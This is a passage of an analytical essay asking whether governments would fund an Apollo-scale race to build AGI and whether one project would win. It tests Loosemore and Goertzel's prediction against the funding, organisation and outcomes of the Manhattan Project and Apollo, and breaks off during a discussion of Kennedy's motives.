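# Would governments fund an AI breakthrough on the scale of Apollo, and who would get there first?

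## The argument and its five steps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as people at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. The Georgetown University think tank CSET gives a similar, loose definition in *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*: the ability to learn any intellectual task that a human can. It credits the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with popularising the term.

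The United States spent a noticeable share of its national income on the atomic bomb in the 1940s and on the Moon landing in the 1960s. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Goertzel and another AI researcher, Richard Loosemore, predicted that governments would do the same for AGI once someone had a working prototype that came close to it. If states race to build AGI, it may end up in different hands than if companies develop it for sale, and whoever finishes first may or may not keep the advantage.

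The prize, on their account, is an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. The research organisation Forethought, in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, describes several loops of this kind, through software, chip technology and chip production, and expects each to level off eventually. Nobody knows how much an explosion would change. Loosemore and Goertzel consider a rise to 100 or 1,000 times human intelligence, and the higher figure might mean a thousand years of science in one year. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a lower figure, a century of technological progress in a few years.

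Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and runs at full speed for four months, about 10^7 seconds, completes 10^22 operations, so ten thousand such chips complete 10^26. Chips and electricity cost money, so training compute is one of the main ways funding turns into capability.

### What Loosemore and Goertzel predicted

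In January 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself. Sandberg suggested seven candidates: economic growth, available investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light. Loosemore and Goertzel replied that none of these was likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. They discussed economic growth and investment together in a few paragraphs.

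They begin with an AGI that already exists or is about to. Its effect on the economy would be so large, they argue, that the growth rate beforehand would hardly matter. Japan's economy was stagnant at the time, yet they had no doubt that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would pay to develop any powerful AGI that somebody demonstrated. If a working prototype approached the level at which an explosion seemed possible, governments would recognise its importance and spare no effort to finish the first fully functional AGI "before the other side does". They compare this effort to Apollo and write that "entire national economies might well be sublimated to the goal". Practical uses in software, finance, the military and espionage would bring in more money.

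They also raise the possibility that AGI research, which attracted little money in 2011, might never attract much, in which case nobody would build the prototype and no race would start. They call this a "permanent winter" and think it too unstable to last, though they admit that as AGI researchers they are biased. Investment already seemed to be recovering, and if that recovery failed, they still expect a boom like the internet's in the late 1990s. Progress in neighbouring fields, from computer hardware to neuroscience, also kept lowering the cost of building an AGI.

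The argument therefore contains two predictions. The first is a race between governments, late in the process, on the model of Apollo. The second is an investment boom like the internet's, which could come much earlier and needs no government involvement, so it could happen even if the race never does.

The Apollo comparison also implies less spending than the language around it suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), Apollo took 0.4% of American gross domestic product (GDP) in its most expensive year. That was a lot for one project, but far less than an entire national economy. The same share of the American economy in 2025, which was roughly $30 trillion, would be $120 billion a year. A race "in the manner of Project Apollo" should mean annual spending of about that size,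 and this version of the prediction is more useful because spending figures can prove it wrong.

Loosemore and Goertzel give little evidence for any of this. They cite no study of how governments respond to new technologies, and Apollo is their only precedent for a state race. In a commentary for the 2012 book version of *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Peter Bishop, a professional futurist, went through the assumptions he found doubtful. He wrote that an AGI might not understand its own design, since people build things without understanding themselves; that the explosion might start from a team of machines rather than the single one Loosemore and Goertzel seemed at first to picture; and that nobody could say how fast it would go. He raised no objection to the claim about investment, but I wouldn't read much into his silence, which leaves the claim untested.

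### The AGI Sputnik

Goertzel had already named the kind of event that might bring in the funding. In *What would it take to move rapidly* (October 2010), he worked out what his own project, OpenCog, needed. OpenCog was open-source software with which he and his colleagues hoped to build an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual character that they could teach and study. He wanted 33 people at about $130,000 a year each. With hardware and an office, the project would cost $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. Hiring cheaper staff outside the United States could reduce the total to perhaps $10 million.

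Goertzel knew people with that kind of money, but they lacked confidence. The AI expert at their local university would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries off, and no donor was going to read Goertzel's own 900-page book. He therefore wanted an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration that would make people take AGI seriously, as the Soviet satellite of 1957 had done for space flight. He hoped it would attract funding for OpenCog "plus a lot of other AGI projects in parallel", but he recognized that building it would also take serious funding.

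The funders in that post are wealthy individuals and institutions, and the sum is pocket change beside Apollo. LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment*, a wiki entry, makes the same point: the analogy does not imply government money. (The entry traces the phrase to a 2011 interview, but Goertzel's post is earlier.)

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) add governments to the argument in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They define an AGI Sputnik moment as an achievement that makes useful human-level AGI in the short to medium term "broadly evident to the public and policy makers". After it, they expect nations to compete. Some might ban the research, but others would continue for the benefits, treaties would move more slowly than the technology, and a hidden AGI project would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. They allow that there could be time for treaties if the moment turned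 out to be largely illusory, with severe technical bottlenecks between the demonstration and actual AGI.

That exception probably deserves more room than they give it. For funding purposes, a demonstration is a result that persuades officials or investors that AGI is within reach. Those officials or investors can be wrong, and experts can disagree with them. A Sputnik moment, Goertzel's phrase for a demonstration that sets off a rapid rise in funding, therefore need not convince experts, including Goertzel. Seven weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, Goertzel (2023) answered the title question of *Is ChatGPT Real Progress Toward Human-Level AGI?* with "not much, perhaps just a teensy bit".

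### From a demonstration to a winner

These claims extend easily into a five-step argument that one project will end up ahead. Different people support different steps.

1. A convincing demonstration comes before the finished technology. Loosemore and Goertzel assert this. Their race starts when a prototype gets close, while there is still something left to finish.
2. Governments respond with very large sums. Loosemore and Goertzel assert this too, with hardly any hedging.
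3. The money speeds the work. Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, suspects that 10 to 50 times the funding would make AI research at least 10 times faster. Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), make the answer depend on whether the field has reached the "runway", the stage at which the science is settled enough for a crash programme (a state effort that spends very heavily to reach one technical goal within a few years) to finish the job.
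4. The money gathers capability in a single project, meaning one organisation that holds most of a country's or the world's capacity to develop the most advanced AI. Loosemore and Goertzel do not claim this. They write of "the various AGI projects taking place around the world". The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner came much closer to it in 2024, with a forecast of a government-led American project.
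5. That project finishes first and stays ahead. Loosemore and Goertzel do not claim this either, although governments would hardly race unless they thought that finishing first mattered. Tomasik doubts it. Any wealthy and technically capable group that was not too far behind, he argues, could use the same methods to speed up its own work.

Loosemore and Goertzel give a reason to doubt the last two steps. They think it unlikely that a team could keep such a long and difficult project secret, and if rivals can see what works, they can copy it. Sandberg's original question was partly about this. Some participants at a workshop had expected an explosion fast enough for the winner to take all, while others had expected one slow enough for several superintelligent systems to emerge.

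The argument as a whole is also less likely to hold than any one of its steps. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). For example, a government could fund AI on the scale of Apollo but spread the money over a dozen laboratories, or it could build a single project and see a rival catch up within a year.

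### How large a surge, and how early

Tomasik was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested that funding for hardware could multiply once a system had demonstrated human-level ability. His reply is also relevant to Loosemore and Goertzel, because they too expect a surge late in the process.

Tomasik accepts that funding could jump by a factor of 10, or maybe 50, in an all-out arms race like that of the Cold War. But he does not think 50 times the hardware would obviously matter, because it would mean having 50 human-level AIs instead of one. He expects the world to have far more than 10,000 AI developers by then, so 50 more workers of human ability would add little. Recruiting people would not help quickly either, since newcomers from other quantitative fields would need years of experience before they produced cutting-edge ideas.

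This seems to conflict with his guess that 10 to 50 times the funding would speed research at least tenfold. I think the two are compatible only if we distinguish fifty copies of one system, which are a small addition to a large field, from fifty times the spending on the whole field. The comparison with 50 workers holds only if each copy works at human speed. Tomasik concedes that a system thinking 10,000 times faster than a person might be worth 10,000 engineers, though this number, like the others here, is a guess. He calls the speed of digital minds and the ability to copy them perhaps the strongest arguments for a rapid takeoff.

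His point about timing seems to me the stronger one.

Tomasik expects the Sputnik moments to come well before human level, because "Companies and militaries aren't stupid enough not to invest massively" in an AI that is close to that level. If so, much of the money will already be in place when the prototype that Loosemore and Goertzel describe appears, leaving less room for a sudden rise in spending. A fiftyfold increase would take a programme that costs 0.01% of GDP to 0.5%, slightly more than Apollo at its peak. If the programme already cost 1% of GDP, the same increase would take it to half of GDP, which no government could pay for.

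### Four questions and one measure

Asking the same four questions about each past or present programme can test the five steps. What prompted the funding? Who paid, and how much as a share of GDP? Was the work done in a single project? Who finished first, and by how long? It is harder to tell from any single case whether the money sped up the work. That requires comparing programmes that had money but made different progress.

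The Congressional Research Service used a slightly different list when it asked whether the bomb and the Moon landing were good models for energy research. It compared funding, perceived threat, the clarity of the goal and the customer for the technology. It found that the government was the customer for both the bomb and the Moon rocket, whereas energy technology had to sell on the market. Most AI does too. It also found that both projects had a goal that anyone could recognise when it was reached. AGI has no such clear endpoint. Loosemore and Goertzel concede that no precise, objective measure of general intelligence extends beyond the human range, so two governments could each announce that they had got there first.

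The measure of a programme's size is its peak share of GDP, meaning its spending in its most expensive year divided by GDP in that year. Apollo spent $3.0 billion in 1966, when US GDP was a little over $800 billion, so its peak share was just under 0.4%.

Total cost in inflation-adjusted dollars is the more familiar figure, but it can mislead badly. The Congressional Research Service estimates that, in 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion and Apollo $98 billion. Apollo cost more than four times as much, but it ran for 14 fiscal years rather than five, in a much richer country, and both programmes peaked at 0.4% of GDP. Federal energy research cost even more than Apollo, at $118 billion between 1974 and 2008, but it never took more than 0.1% of GDP in a year.

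Adjusting for inflation also doesn't measure how much a country is willing to give up, which is what Loosemore and Goertzel made a prediction about. In *A new accounting for Apollo* (2019), Casey Dreier calculated the cost of the whole lunar effort, including the robotic probes and Gemini flights that prepared for it, in two ways. Using a price index for aerospace work, he got $288 billion in 2019 dollars, roughly what NASA would have had to pay to do the same things again. As an equal share of the 2019 economy, the cost was $702 billion, and this larger number shows how much the country was willing to give up. The inflation-adjusted figure also needs constant updating, unlike the share of GDP in 1966. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* now puts the same lunar effort at $338 billion in 2025 dollars.

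Measuring spending as a share of GDP also lets us compare Chinese and European programmes with American ones without an exchange rate, and it works for companies' spending as well as governments'. It avoids a distortion that comes from using the share of the federal budget instead. By that measure, Apollo (2.2% at its peak) looks twice as large as the Manhattan Project (1%), largely because the government was spending so much on everything else in the 1940s.

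The peak share of GDP doesn't show how long a programme lasted. A country that spends 0.4% of GDP for one year gets the same score as one that spends it every year for ten years, so a programme's length has to be reported alongside its peak. Levin and Maas give the International Space Station as an example of a long programme with a relatively low peak. The station is the most expensive single object in history and cost about $11 billion to $15 billion a year for ten years, but as a share of GDP it cost much less than the bomb or the Moon landing.

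## The Manhattan Project, a crash programme on known physics

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the nearest precedent for the race that Loosemore and Goertzel predict. The American government feared that a rival was ahead, spent as large a share of GDP as it later would on Apollo, and finished first. But it did not wait for a prototype, and had already spent more than three-quarters of the money when scientists exploded the first bomb in July 1945.

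### Four years from fission to full commitment

In December 1938, two radiochemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium atoms broke into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons hit them. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that this splitting, which Frisch named fission, released a great deal of energy. It also released more neutrons. If those neutrons split more atoms, they could start a self-sustaining chain reaction, which would cause an explosion if unchecked. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought the news to the United States in January 1939, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history for the US Energy Department (Gosling, 2010).

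Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to America, worried that Germany would build a bomb first, and in August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt took more than two months to see Alexander Sachs, the economist presenting the letter. Roosevelt worried at first about finding the money, but the next morning he agreed to look into uranium. Adamson, an army officer on the committee Roosevelt set up, thought the refugees wanted government money for their own research. According to TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first*, he told them that morale, not weapons, won wars. The government's first payment, in February 1940, was $6,000.

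Private foundations paid for most of the work in 1939 and 1940. Vannevar Bush, who ran Roosevelt's new science agencies, then asked the National Academy of Sciences whether uranium would matter in the coming war. Its committee replied in May 1941 that a bomb was possible at some unknown date, but certainly not before 1945. In July, a second committee could promise no immediate applications, and neither report gave Bush a reason to spend much more.

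Britain's MAUD Committee, a group of physicists studying whether a nuclear weapon was possible, changed his mind. It estimated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare isotope that fissions easily, would make a bomb small enough for an existing aircraft. It put the cost of a plant that could supply three bombs a month at £5 million and expected material for the first bomb by the end of 1943, according to its text in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *MAUD Committee Report*. The members wrote that they had started "with more skepticism than belief" and admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale.

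A draft reached Bush in July 1941, but the American uranium committee hardly reacted. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain in late August to find out why. In an account quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Britain's Early Input* (2014), he said that the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, had locked the British papers in his safe without showing them to the other members. Oliphant told the committee to work on nothing but the bomb, which he said would cost $25 million. He then lobbied Bush, the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence, and James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser to Bush. Conant had wanted to shelve uranium research until after the war, but the museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) records that he changed his mind in September, deciding that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first".

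The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks this British push mattered far more than Einstein's letter. In *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), he considers it unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 without that push. The historian Mark Walker emphasises fear of Germany. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, he finds it difficult to imagine such spending without credible reports of a German project. The two explanations are compatible. Fear of Germany had been present since 1939, but it first led to a payment of only $6,000. Large sums followed only after scientists whom Bush trusted had estimated the bomb's size, its cost and when it could be ready.

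The government committed the money in stages. Bush saw Roosevelt in October 1941, and in November a third academy committee broadly confirmed the British findings and put the cost of separating uranium-235 at $50 million to $100 million. Roosevelt gave his approval in January 1942, the month after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and in March he wrote that time was "very much of the essence". On December 28, 1942 he approved full-scale plants, for which Bush had itemised costs of about $500 million. Officials had taken four years from the discovery of fission to commit themselves, and the project then took about two and a half years to build a bomb.

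The forecasts that had persuaded them were badly wrong. The bomb was ready in mid-1945, as the academy committee that had disappointed Bush had predicted. The Congressional Research Service gives the original estimate as about $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and the final cost as $2.2 billion, nearly ninety times the figure Oliphant had quoted. Roosevelt approved a series of smaller sums, so nobody in 1941 chose to spend 0.4% of GDP on a bomb. In February 1944, with construction near its peak, congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about the project gave the War Department effectively unlimited funds.

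The government committed money to the Manhattan Project before physicists had produced a striking demonstration. On December 1, 1942, General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. The next day, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium. A calculation had been enough to justify the spending, because physicists could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed before they had any to test. Nobody can make a similar calculation for AGI, so officials may well need to see something working before they fund it.

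### Half a million people and several routes

The project grew extremely fast. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found that it employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Many stayed only briefly, and turnover at the Hanford construction site in Washington state averaged 20% a month. He estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the end of the war.

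Another historian, Stan Norris, posted monthly accounts from an official history in a comment below the article. Monthly spending rose from under $1 million in December 1942 to $111 million in August 1944. Annual spending peaked in 1944 at $939 million, or 0.42% of that year's US GDP of roughly $224 billion. The Congressional Research Service must be mistaken in naming 1946 as the peak year, because the same accounts show only $281 million for 1946, about 0.1% of GDP.

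Most of the money went on making the explosive. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the common form, uranium-238, so engineers had to separate the two using a weight difference of about 1%. Plutonium avoided this problem, because a reactor could make it from uranium-238 and chemists could then extract it. In May 1942 the scientists advising Bush compared four methods, could not tell which would turn out best, and recommended pursuing all four at once. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists what each plant had cost by the end of 1945.

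| Route to bomb material | How it works | Plant | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Uranium-235 gas passes slightly faster through a very fine barrier | K-25, Oak Ridge | $512 million |
| Electromagnetic separation | A magnetic field bends the path of the lighter atoms more | Y-12, Oak Ridge | $478 million |
| Plutonium | A reactor converts uranium-238 | Hanford | $390 million |
| Liquid thermal diffusion | The lighter isotope gathers near the hot wall of a pipe | S-50, Oak Ridge | $16 million |
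| Centrifuge | The lighter isotope stays nearer the centre of a spinning cylinder | None: cancelled in November 1942 | |

The leaders rejected liquid thermal diffusion in 1940 but later revived it. They spent $27 million on heavy-water plants in case graphite failed in the reactors. They considered relying solely on Lawrence's electromagnetic method, but Conant talked them out of it. To save time, they skipped the pilot plants that any manufacturer would have built first, which led to shutdowns and constant repairs.

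Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost. About 80% went on the plants that produced the uranium and plutonium (Wellerstein 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*). These figures support Wellerstein's view that the project was more industrial production than scientific research.

### One American project, nine German institutes

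In 1941 the American work was spread across university teams, several of them competing to have their own separation method chosen. They came under one command when research turned into construction. Bush's civilian agency lacked the resources to build full-scale plants, according to the nuclear museum, whereas the Army Corps of Engineers had them, and the Army could also keep a secret. Groves took over in September 1942. Within two days he had moved to buy the Tennessee site that his predecessor had hesitated over, and had secured a higher priority for scarce materials.

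Secrecy also let him make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, Gosling writes, as long as the White House supported him. The British joined because they lacked the resources for a full programme of their own while fighting for survival. They reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to every site. The project therefore had nearly all of the Western Allies' capacity to build a bomb, but it still backed several technical routes and relied on private contractors.

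Germany had a head start, because fission was discovered there and a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin worked on uranium from the spring of 1940. But in December 1941, with the war in the east going badly, the army had to concentrate on weapons that would produce results within about nine months, and it began to withdraw from the uranium work. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, according to Time's *Heisenberg's War*. DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* dates the end of the weapons programme to the following month, when the research was split among nine institutes. The scientists thought separating the isotopes would take at least five years.

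After the war the British held ten of these scientists in a country house and secretly recorded them. Heisenberg said they would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to ask their government for 120,000 men. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker claimed that the physicists had not wanted to succeed, which Erich Bagge, another detainee, called absurd. All of them had just heard about Hiroshima and had reasons to excuse themselves, so what they said about their motives is weak evidence. The practical causes are easier to establish. Reed (2025) lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among them in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's history.

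According to a note in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States had little reliable intelligence on the German effort until late in the war, and only then learned that it had foundered by mid-1942. Roosevelt therefore approved the full programme about six months after the German effort had failed. Believing that it is in a race can be enough for a state to fund a crash programme, and secrecy makes that belief hard to correct.

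### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Part of that American lead came from the Soviet Union's late start. Walker finds it hard to imagine a comparable Soviet effort without the Manhattan Project and the attacks on Japan. Hiroshima spurred Moscow as Sputnik later spurred Washington, because it proved to everyone that a bomb would work.

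Soviet intelligence already knew a good deal by then. British discussions of the MAUD report probably first alerted Soviet intelligence to the project, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for technical information. Later Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet designers copied it closely for their first test. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

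Stolen drawings could show Soviet engineers which design worked and which mistakes to avoid, but they still had to do the expensive work of finding uranium and building the reactors and factories. Wellerstein cites estimates that the Soviet programme employed about 600,000 people out of a population of 170 million, about the same proportion as in the United States. Theft might save more of the work in AI, because a finished model is a file that a thief can copy, although running it on a large scale still takes a lot of hardware.

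The United States used its lead to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and Japan surrendered within days. After that, the American nuclear monopoly had less effect than one might expect. It did not stop the Soviet Union from consolidating control of eastern Europe, rejecting the American plan for international control of atomic energy, blockading West Berlin in 1948, when the United States had only around 50 bombs, or building its own bomb. The monopoly may have deterred something worse, but that is hard to establish either way.

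### When money can buy the result

The money almost certainly sped up the work. Britain had the clearest plan in 1941 but could not pay for it, and Germany had capable physicists but never reached the industrial stage. But the same money would have done little good ten years earlier. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas imagine the US government spending 4% or even 40% of its GDP, rather than 0.4%, on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932. It would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. James Chadwick identified the neutron only in 1932, and nobody knew about fission. Officials could not have paid teams to separate isotopes or shape explosive charges, because nobody yet knew these problems needed solving.

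Levin and Maas describe the difference in terms of a problem's surface area, meaning how far it can be divided into parts that many teams can work on at once. A problem with a small surface area needs a sequence of insights, each dependent on the last, so hiring more people does little to speed it up. The surface area grows as theory advances. The runway begins when the surface area is large enough for a crash programme to finish within several years what might otherwise take more than a decade.

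Levin and Maas date the bomb's runway to 1942, but much was still uncertain that summer. Nobody had achieved a chain reaction, and the world's supply of pure plutonium was a microscopic sample. Robert Oppenheimer's theorists had concluded that a bomb would need about twice as much material as earlier estimates had suggested, and DuPont thought it unlikely that anyone could mass-produce plutonium by 1945. The physics was settled enough to show where money would be useful, but not enough to guarantee a bomb, so the project pursued several routes in parallel. Governments can also misjudge when to start. Levin and Maas accept that nine out of ten attempts at AGI might start too early, but argue that the tenth would still justify taking the prospect seriously.

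In 2020 they saw three possibilities for AGI:

- Researchers are approaching the runway but have not reached it. Basic discoveries are still missing, perhaps including whole mechanisms of human thought. Levin and Maas considered this the most likely.
- The field is already on the runway. If larger models, more data and more computing power are enough, a government could overtake a company such as OpenAI simply by outspending it.
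- There is no runway. One last insight, cheap to apply, suddenly turns existing hardware and software into AGI, and at no point would an enormous budget have helped much.

They thought the last unlikely because the bomb, the Moon landing, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider had all required large-scale engineering. This is weak evidence, because a list of megaprojects leaves out discoveries that didn't need one.

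Levin and Maas thought the field had not yet reached the runway mainly because of how people with inside knowledge behaved. No AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, few leading researchers claimed to have a full plan for AGI, and there were no credible rumours of a secret state programme. Several laboratories now raise far more than that, although Levin and Maas assumed that private firms could not mount an effort on the Manhattan Project's scale. By their own reasoning, the second possibility deserves much more weight in 2026 than they gave it.

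Levin and Maas expect cooperation to break down quickly if governments come to believe that they are on the runway, because each would reason that "if we can sprint to AGI, so can the other side". Frisch and his fellow refugee Rudolf Peierls made much the same argument in their March 1940 memorandum on how a uranium bomb might work. They pointed out that the relevant theory was public, so Germany might already be building one.

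Levin and Maas suggest six signs that could show how near the runway is:

1. Researchers can list sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI.
2. They can estimate its "production function", meaning how far performance improves with more training time, data or computing power.
3. Progress depends mainly on things that money can buy in quantity, such as hardware, and less on rare theoretical talent.
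4. There are several ways round each likely obstacle, and teams can try them in parallel.
5. Experiments give quick results.
6. Well-informed organisations change their behaviour. A laboratory might suddenly look for much more money, or a government might turn nationalistic about research or put unexplained funds into private partnerships.

The bomb project showed most of these signs in 1942 but did badly on the fifth, since nobody could test a small nuclear explosion. AI in 2026 does well on the second, third and sixth. Developers can predict fairly accurately how much a language model's errors in predicting text will fall as training compute rises, and most of the money goes on chips and data centres. The first sign is largely missing, because predicting text better is not the same as AGI and experts disagree on what remains to be solved. The sixth may be weak evidence, because investors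 often copy one another and a rush of money may reflect only imitation.

### Five differences from AI

Two other writers, the historian of science Martin and the philosopher Halina, doubted in 2019 that the comparison with the bomb was useful at all. Some of the five reasons they gave in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* have held up better than others.

Martin and Halina's first argument was that the hard science came before the Manhattan Project, which could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics. AI researchers did not understand the principles behind intelligence, so a crash programme in AI would be a much riskier investment. Researchers still lack that understanding, but this has been less of an obstacle than Martin and Halina implied. Developers have made AI systems far more capable since 2019 without a theory of why they work. Martin and Halina also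 slightly overstated the contrast, since much remained unproven in 1942.

The objection about the goal has held up better. Building a bomb was a narrow technical problem with an obvious endpoint, and AGI still has no such endpoint. A government could fund a specific system, such as one for guiding missiles, and know when it was finished, but it would not be trying to build AGI.

Their point about gathering experts also still applies. Refugees from Nazi Europe joined a strong generation of American physicists in the 1930s, and during the war the government could direct almost all of them to one task. Today's AI experts work for competing companies in more than one country, and many would refuse to move to a remote government laboratory under military secrecy. Levin and Maas reply that a state could instead secretly support private firms and spread the work over many sites, since computing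 needs less concentrated infrastructure than nuclear physics did.

Martin and Halina put the Manhattan Project at about $30 billion in current dollars and found that national AI strategies offered only a fraction of that, with the largest at nearly $2 billion. They expected that it would take the whole world several decades to spend as much on AI as the Manhattan Project did on the bomb. Companies now spend more than that on AI in a single year. The objection now holds only in that this money is divided among rivals, whereas the bomb's funding went to one coordinated project.

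The last difference was urgency. The bomb's builders feared that Hitler would build one first, and nothing about AI frightened people that much in 2019. This difference has narrowed now that American officials talk openly of a race with China, though there is still no war to justify conscripting scientists or spending in secret. Germany was never close to building a bomb, so if a mistaken fear was enough to drive the project in 1942, one about China could be enough to drive a similar project in AI.

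Martin and Halina preferred to compare AI with the electricity grid, which private companies built piecemeal and governments regulated later. They conceded one similarity to the bomb, that the people who build a technology may have little say over its use. In the Franck Report of 1945, physicists at the University of Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon, partly because they expected an arms race to follow, but the government did so within two months.

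## Apollo, public money after a rival's success

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first human into orbit, the United States committed to landing people on the Moon. Congress voted on Apollo's budget in public every year, whereas the Manhattan Project had spent its money in secret. Newspapers treated each Soviet success as an American defeat. Loosemore and Goertzel chose Apollo as their model, so it matters why the government paid for it.

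### From Sputnik to Gagarin

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, an 84-kilogram sphere with a radio transmitter. The rocket worried Americans more than the satellite did, because a rocket that could reach orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. A month later, a second Sputnik took a dog into orbit. In December, the United States first tried to launch a satellite, one the size of a grapefruit, but the rocket exploded on the launch pad.

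President Eisenhower thought the alarm excessive but could not ignore it. Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the Senate, held weeks of hearings on missiles and space. Within a year, Congress had voted money for science teaching and created NASA, a civilian space agency. The Defense Department had also set up ARPA, a research agency that later paid for much early work on computing. Time's *Space Still Moonward Bound* puts NASA's budget at $117 million in 1958. By 1961 it was $964 million, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the lunar spacecraft.

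The eightfold rise in NASA's budget in three years makes Sputnik a "Sputnik moment" as the term is used here, but the budget was still less than 0.2% of GDP, and almost none of the increase was for the Moon. Apollo received $1 million in 1961, for studies. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* describes how NASA's engineers chose the name and, in October 1960, hired three aerospace firms to study a lunar flight. Keith Glennan, the agency's first head, still wanted a clearer statement of the reasons for going to the Moon before he spent the $15 billion he expected it to cost.

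Eisenhower refused outright to fund a moon landing. He had learned of the lunar plans only in May 1960, from NASA's budget request, and asked his science adviser to examine them. The resulting panel estimated that a landing would cost $26 billion to $38 billion on top of the flights leading up to it, and could not happen until after 1975. According to the introduction to NASA's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space, December 16, 1960* (1960), Eisenhower would not "hock his jewels" for it, an allusion to the Spanish monarchs who had paid for Columbus's voyage.

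John F. Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, hesitated too. On April 12 the Soviet pilot Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth. Two days later Kennedy discussed a Moon landing with James Webb, his new head of NASA, but put off a decision because Webb's estimate of more than $20 billion was too high, according to *Reevaluating NASA’s Priorities*. On April 17 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba and surrendered within three days.

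On April 20 Kennedy sent Johnson, by then his vice president, a one-page list of questions, *Memorandum for Vice President* (Kennedy, 1961). He asked whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a space laboratory, a trip round the Moon, an uncrewed landing or a crewed landing and return, and whether any other programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". He also asked what it would cost, which kind of rocket to favour, and whether people were working 24 hours a day. He did not ask about science or what anyone would do on the Moon.

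The answers explain why Kennedy chose the Moon. Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy, saw no chance of putting a laboratory in space first, because the Soviet Union already had rockets that could launch one. But in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, he did see a chance of landing people on the Moon first, in 1967 at the earliest and probably at a cost of $33 billion. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun was more confident. In *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961), he gave the country "an excellent chance" of landing first, because a landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as anything the Soviets then had. Both countries would have to build it from scratch, so the Soviet head start would matter little. He expected a landing in 1967 or 1968 if the country made an all-out effort.

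Johnson spent the next two weeks winning over senators and businessmen, and asked doubters whether they would "rather have us be a second-rate nation". On May 25 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a moon landing before the end of the decade. He warned of "very heavy costs" and told Congress to decide against the project now if it would not bear them (quoted in Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). The United States then had 15 minutes of experience in human space flight, all from one astronaut's suborbital trip over the Atlantic.

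The political scientist John Logsdon, in Issues in Science and Technology's *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today*, concludes that a "Gagarin moment", not a Sputnik moment, brought the massive funding. Even Gagarin's flight was probably not enough alone, since Kennedy balked at the cost two days later. The historian Roger Launius, writing for E-International Relations, counts the flight and the Bay of Pigs as only two of several causes of a wider Cold War crisis. These events came too close together to separate their effects. Sputnik still mattered because it had led to the agency, the engineers and the feasibility studies, and without them Johnson could not have given Kennedy an answer in eight days.

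### What Kennedy was paying for

Kennedy explained his motives most bluntly in November 1962, when he met Webb and other officials to discuss whether NASA needed another $440 million that year. The meeting was taped, and the recording became public only in 2001, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting at the White House on Human Spaceflight*. That delay makes the recording better evidence than his speeches, although Kennedy knew that the tape was running.

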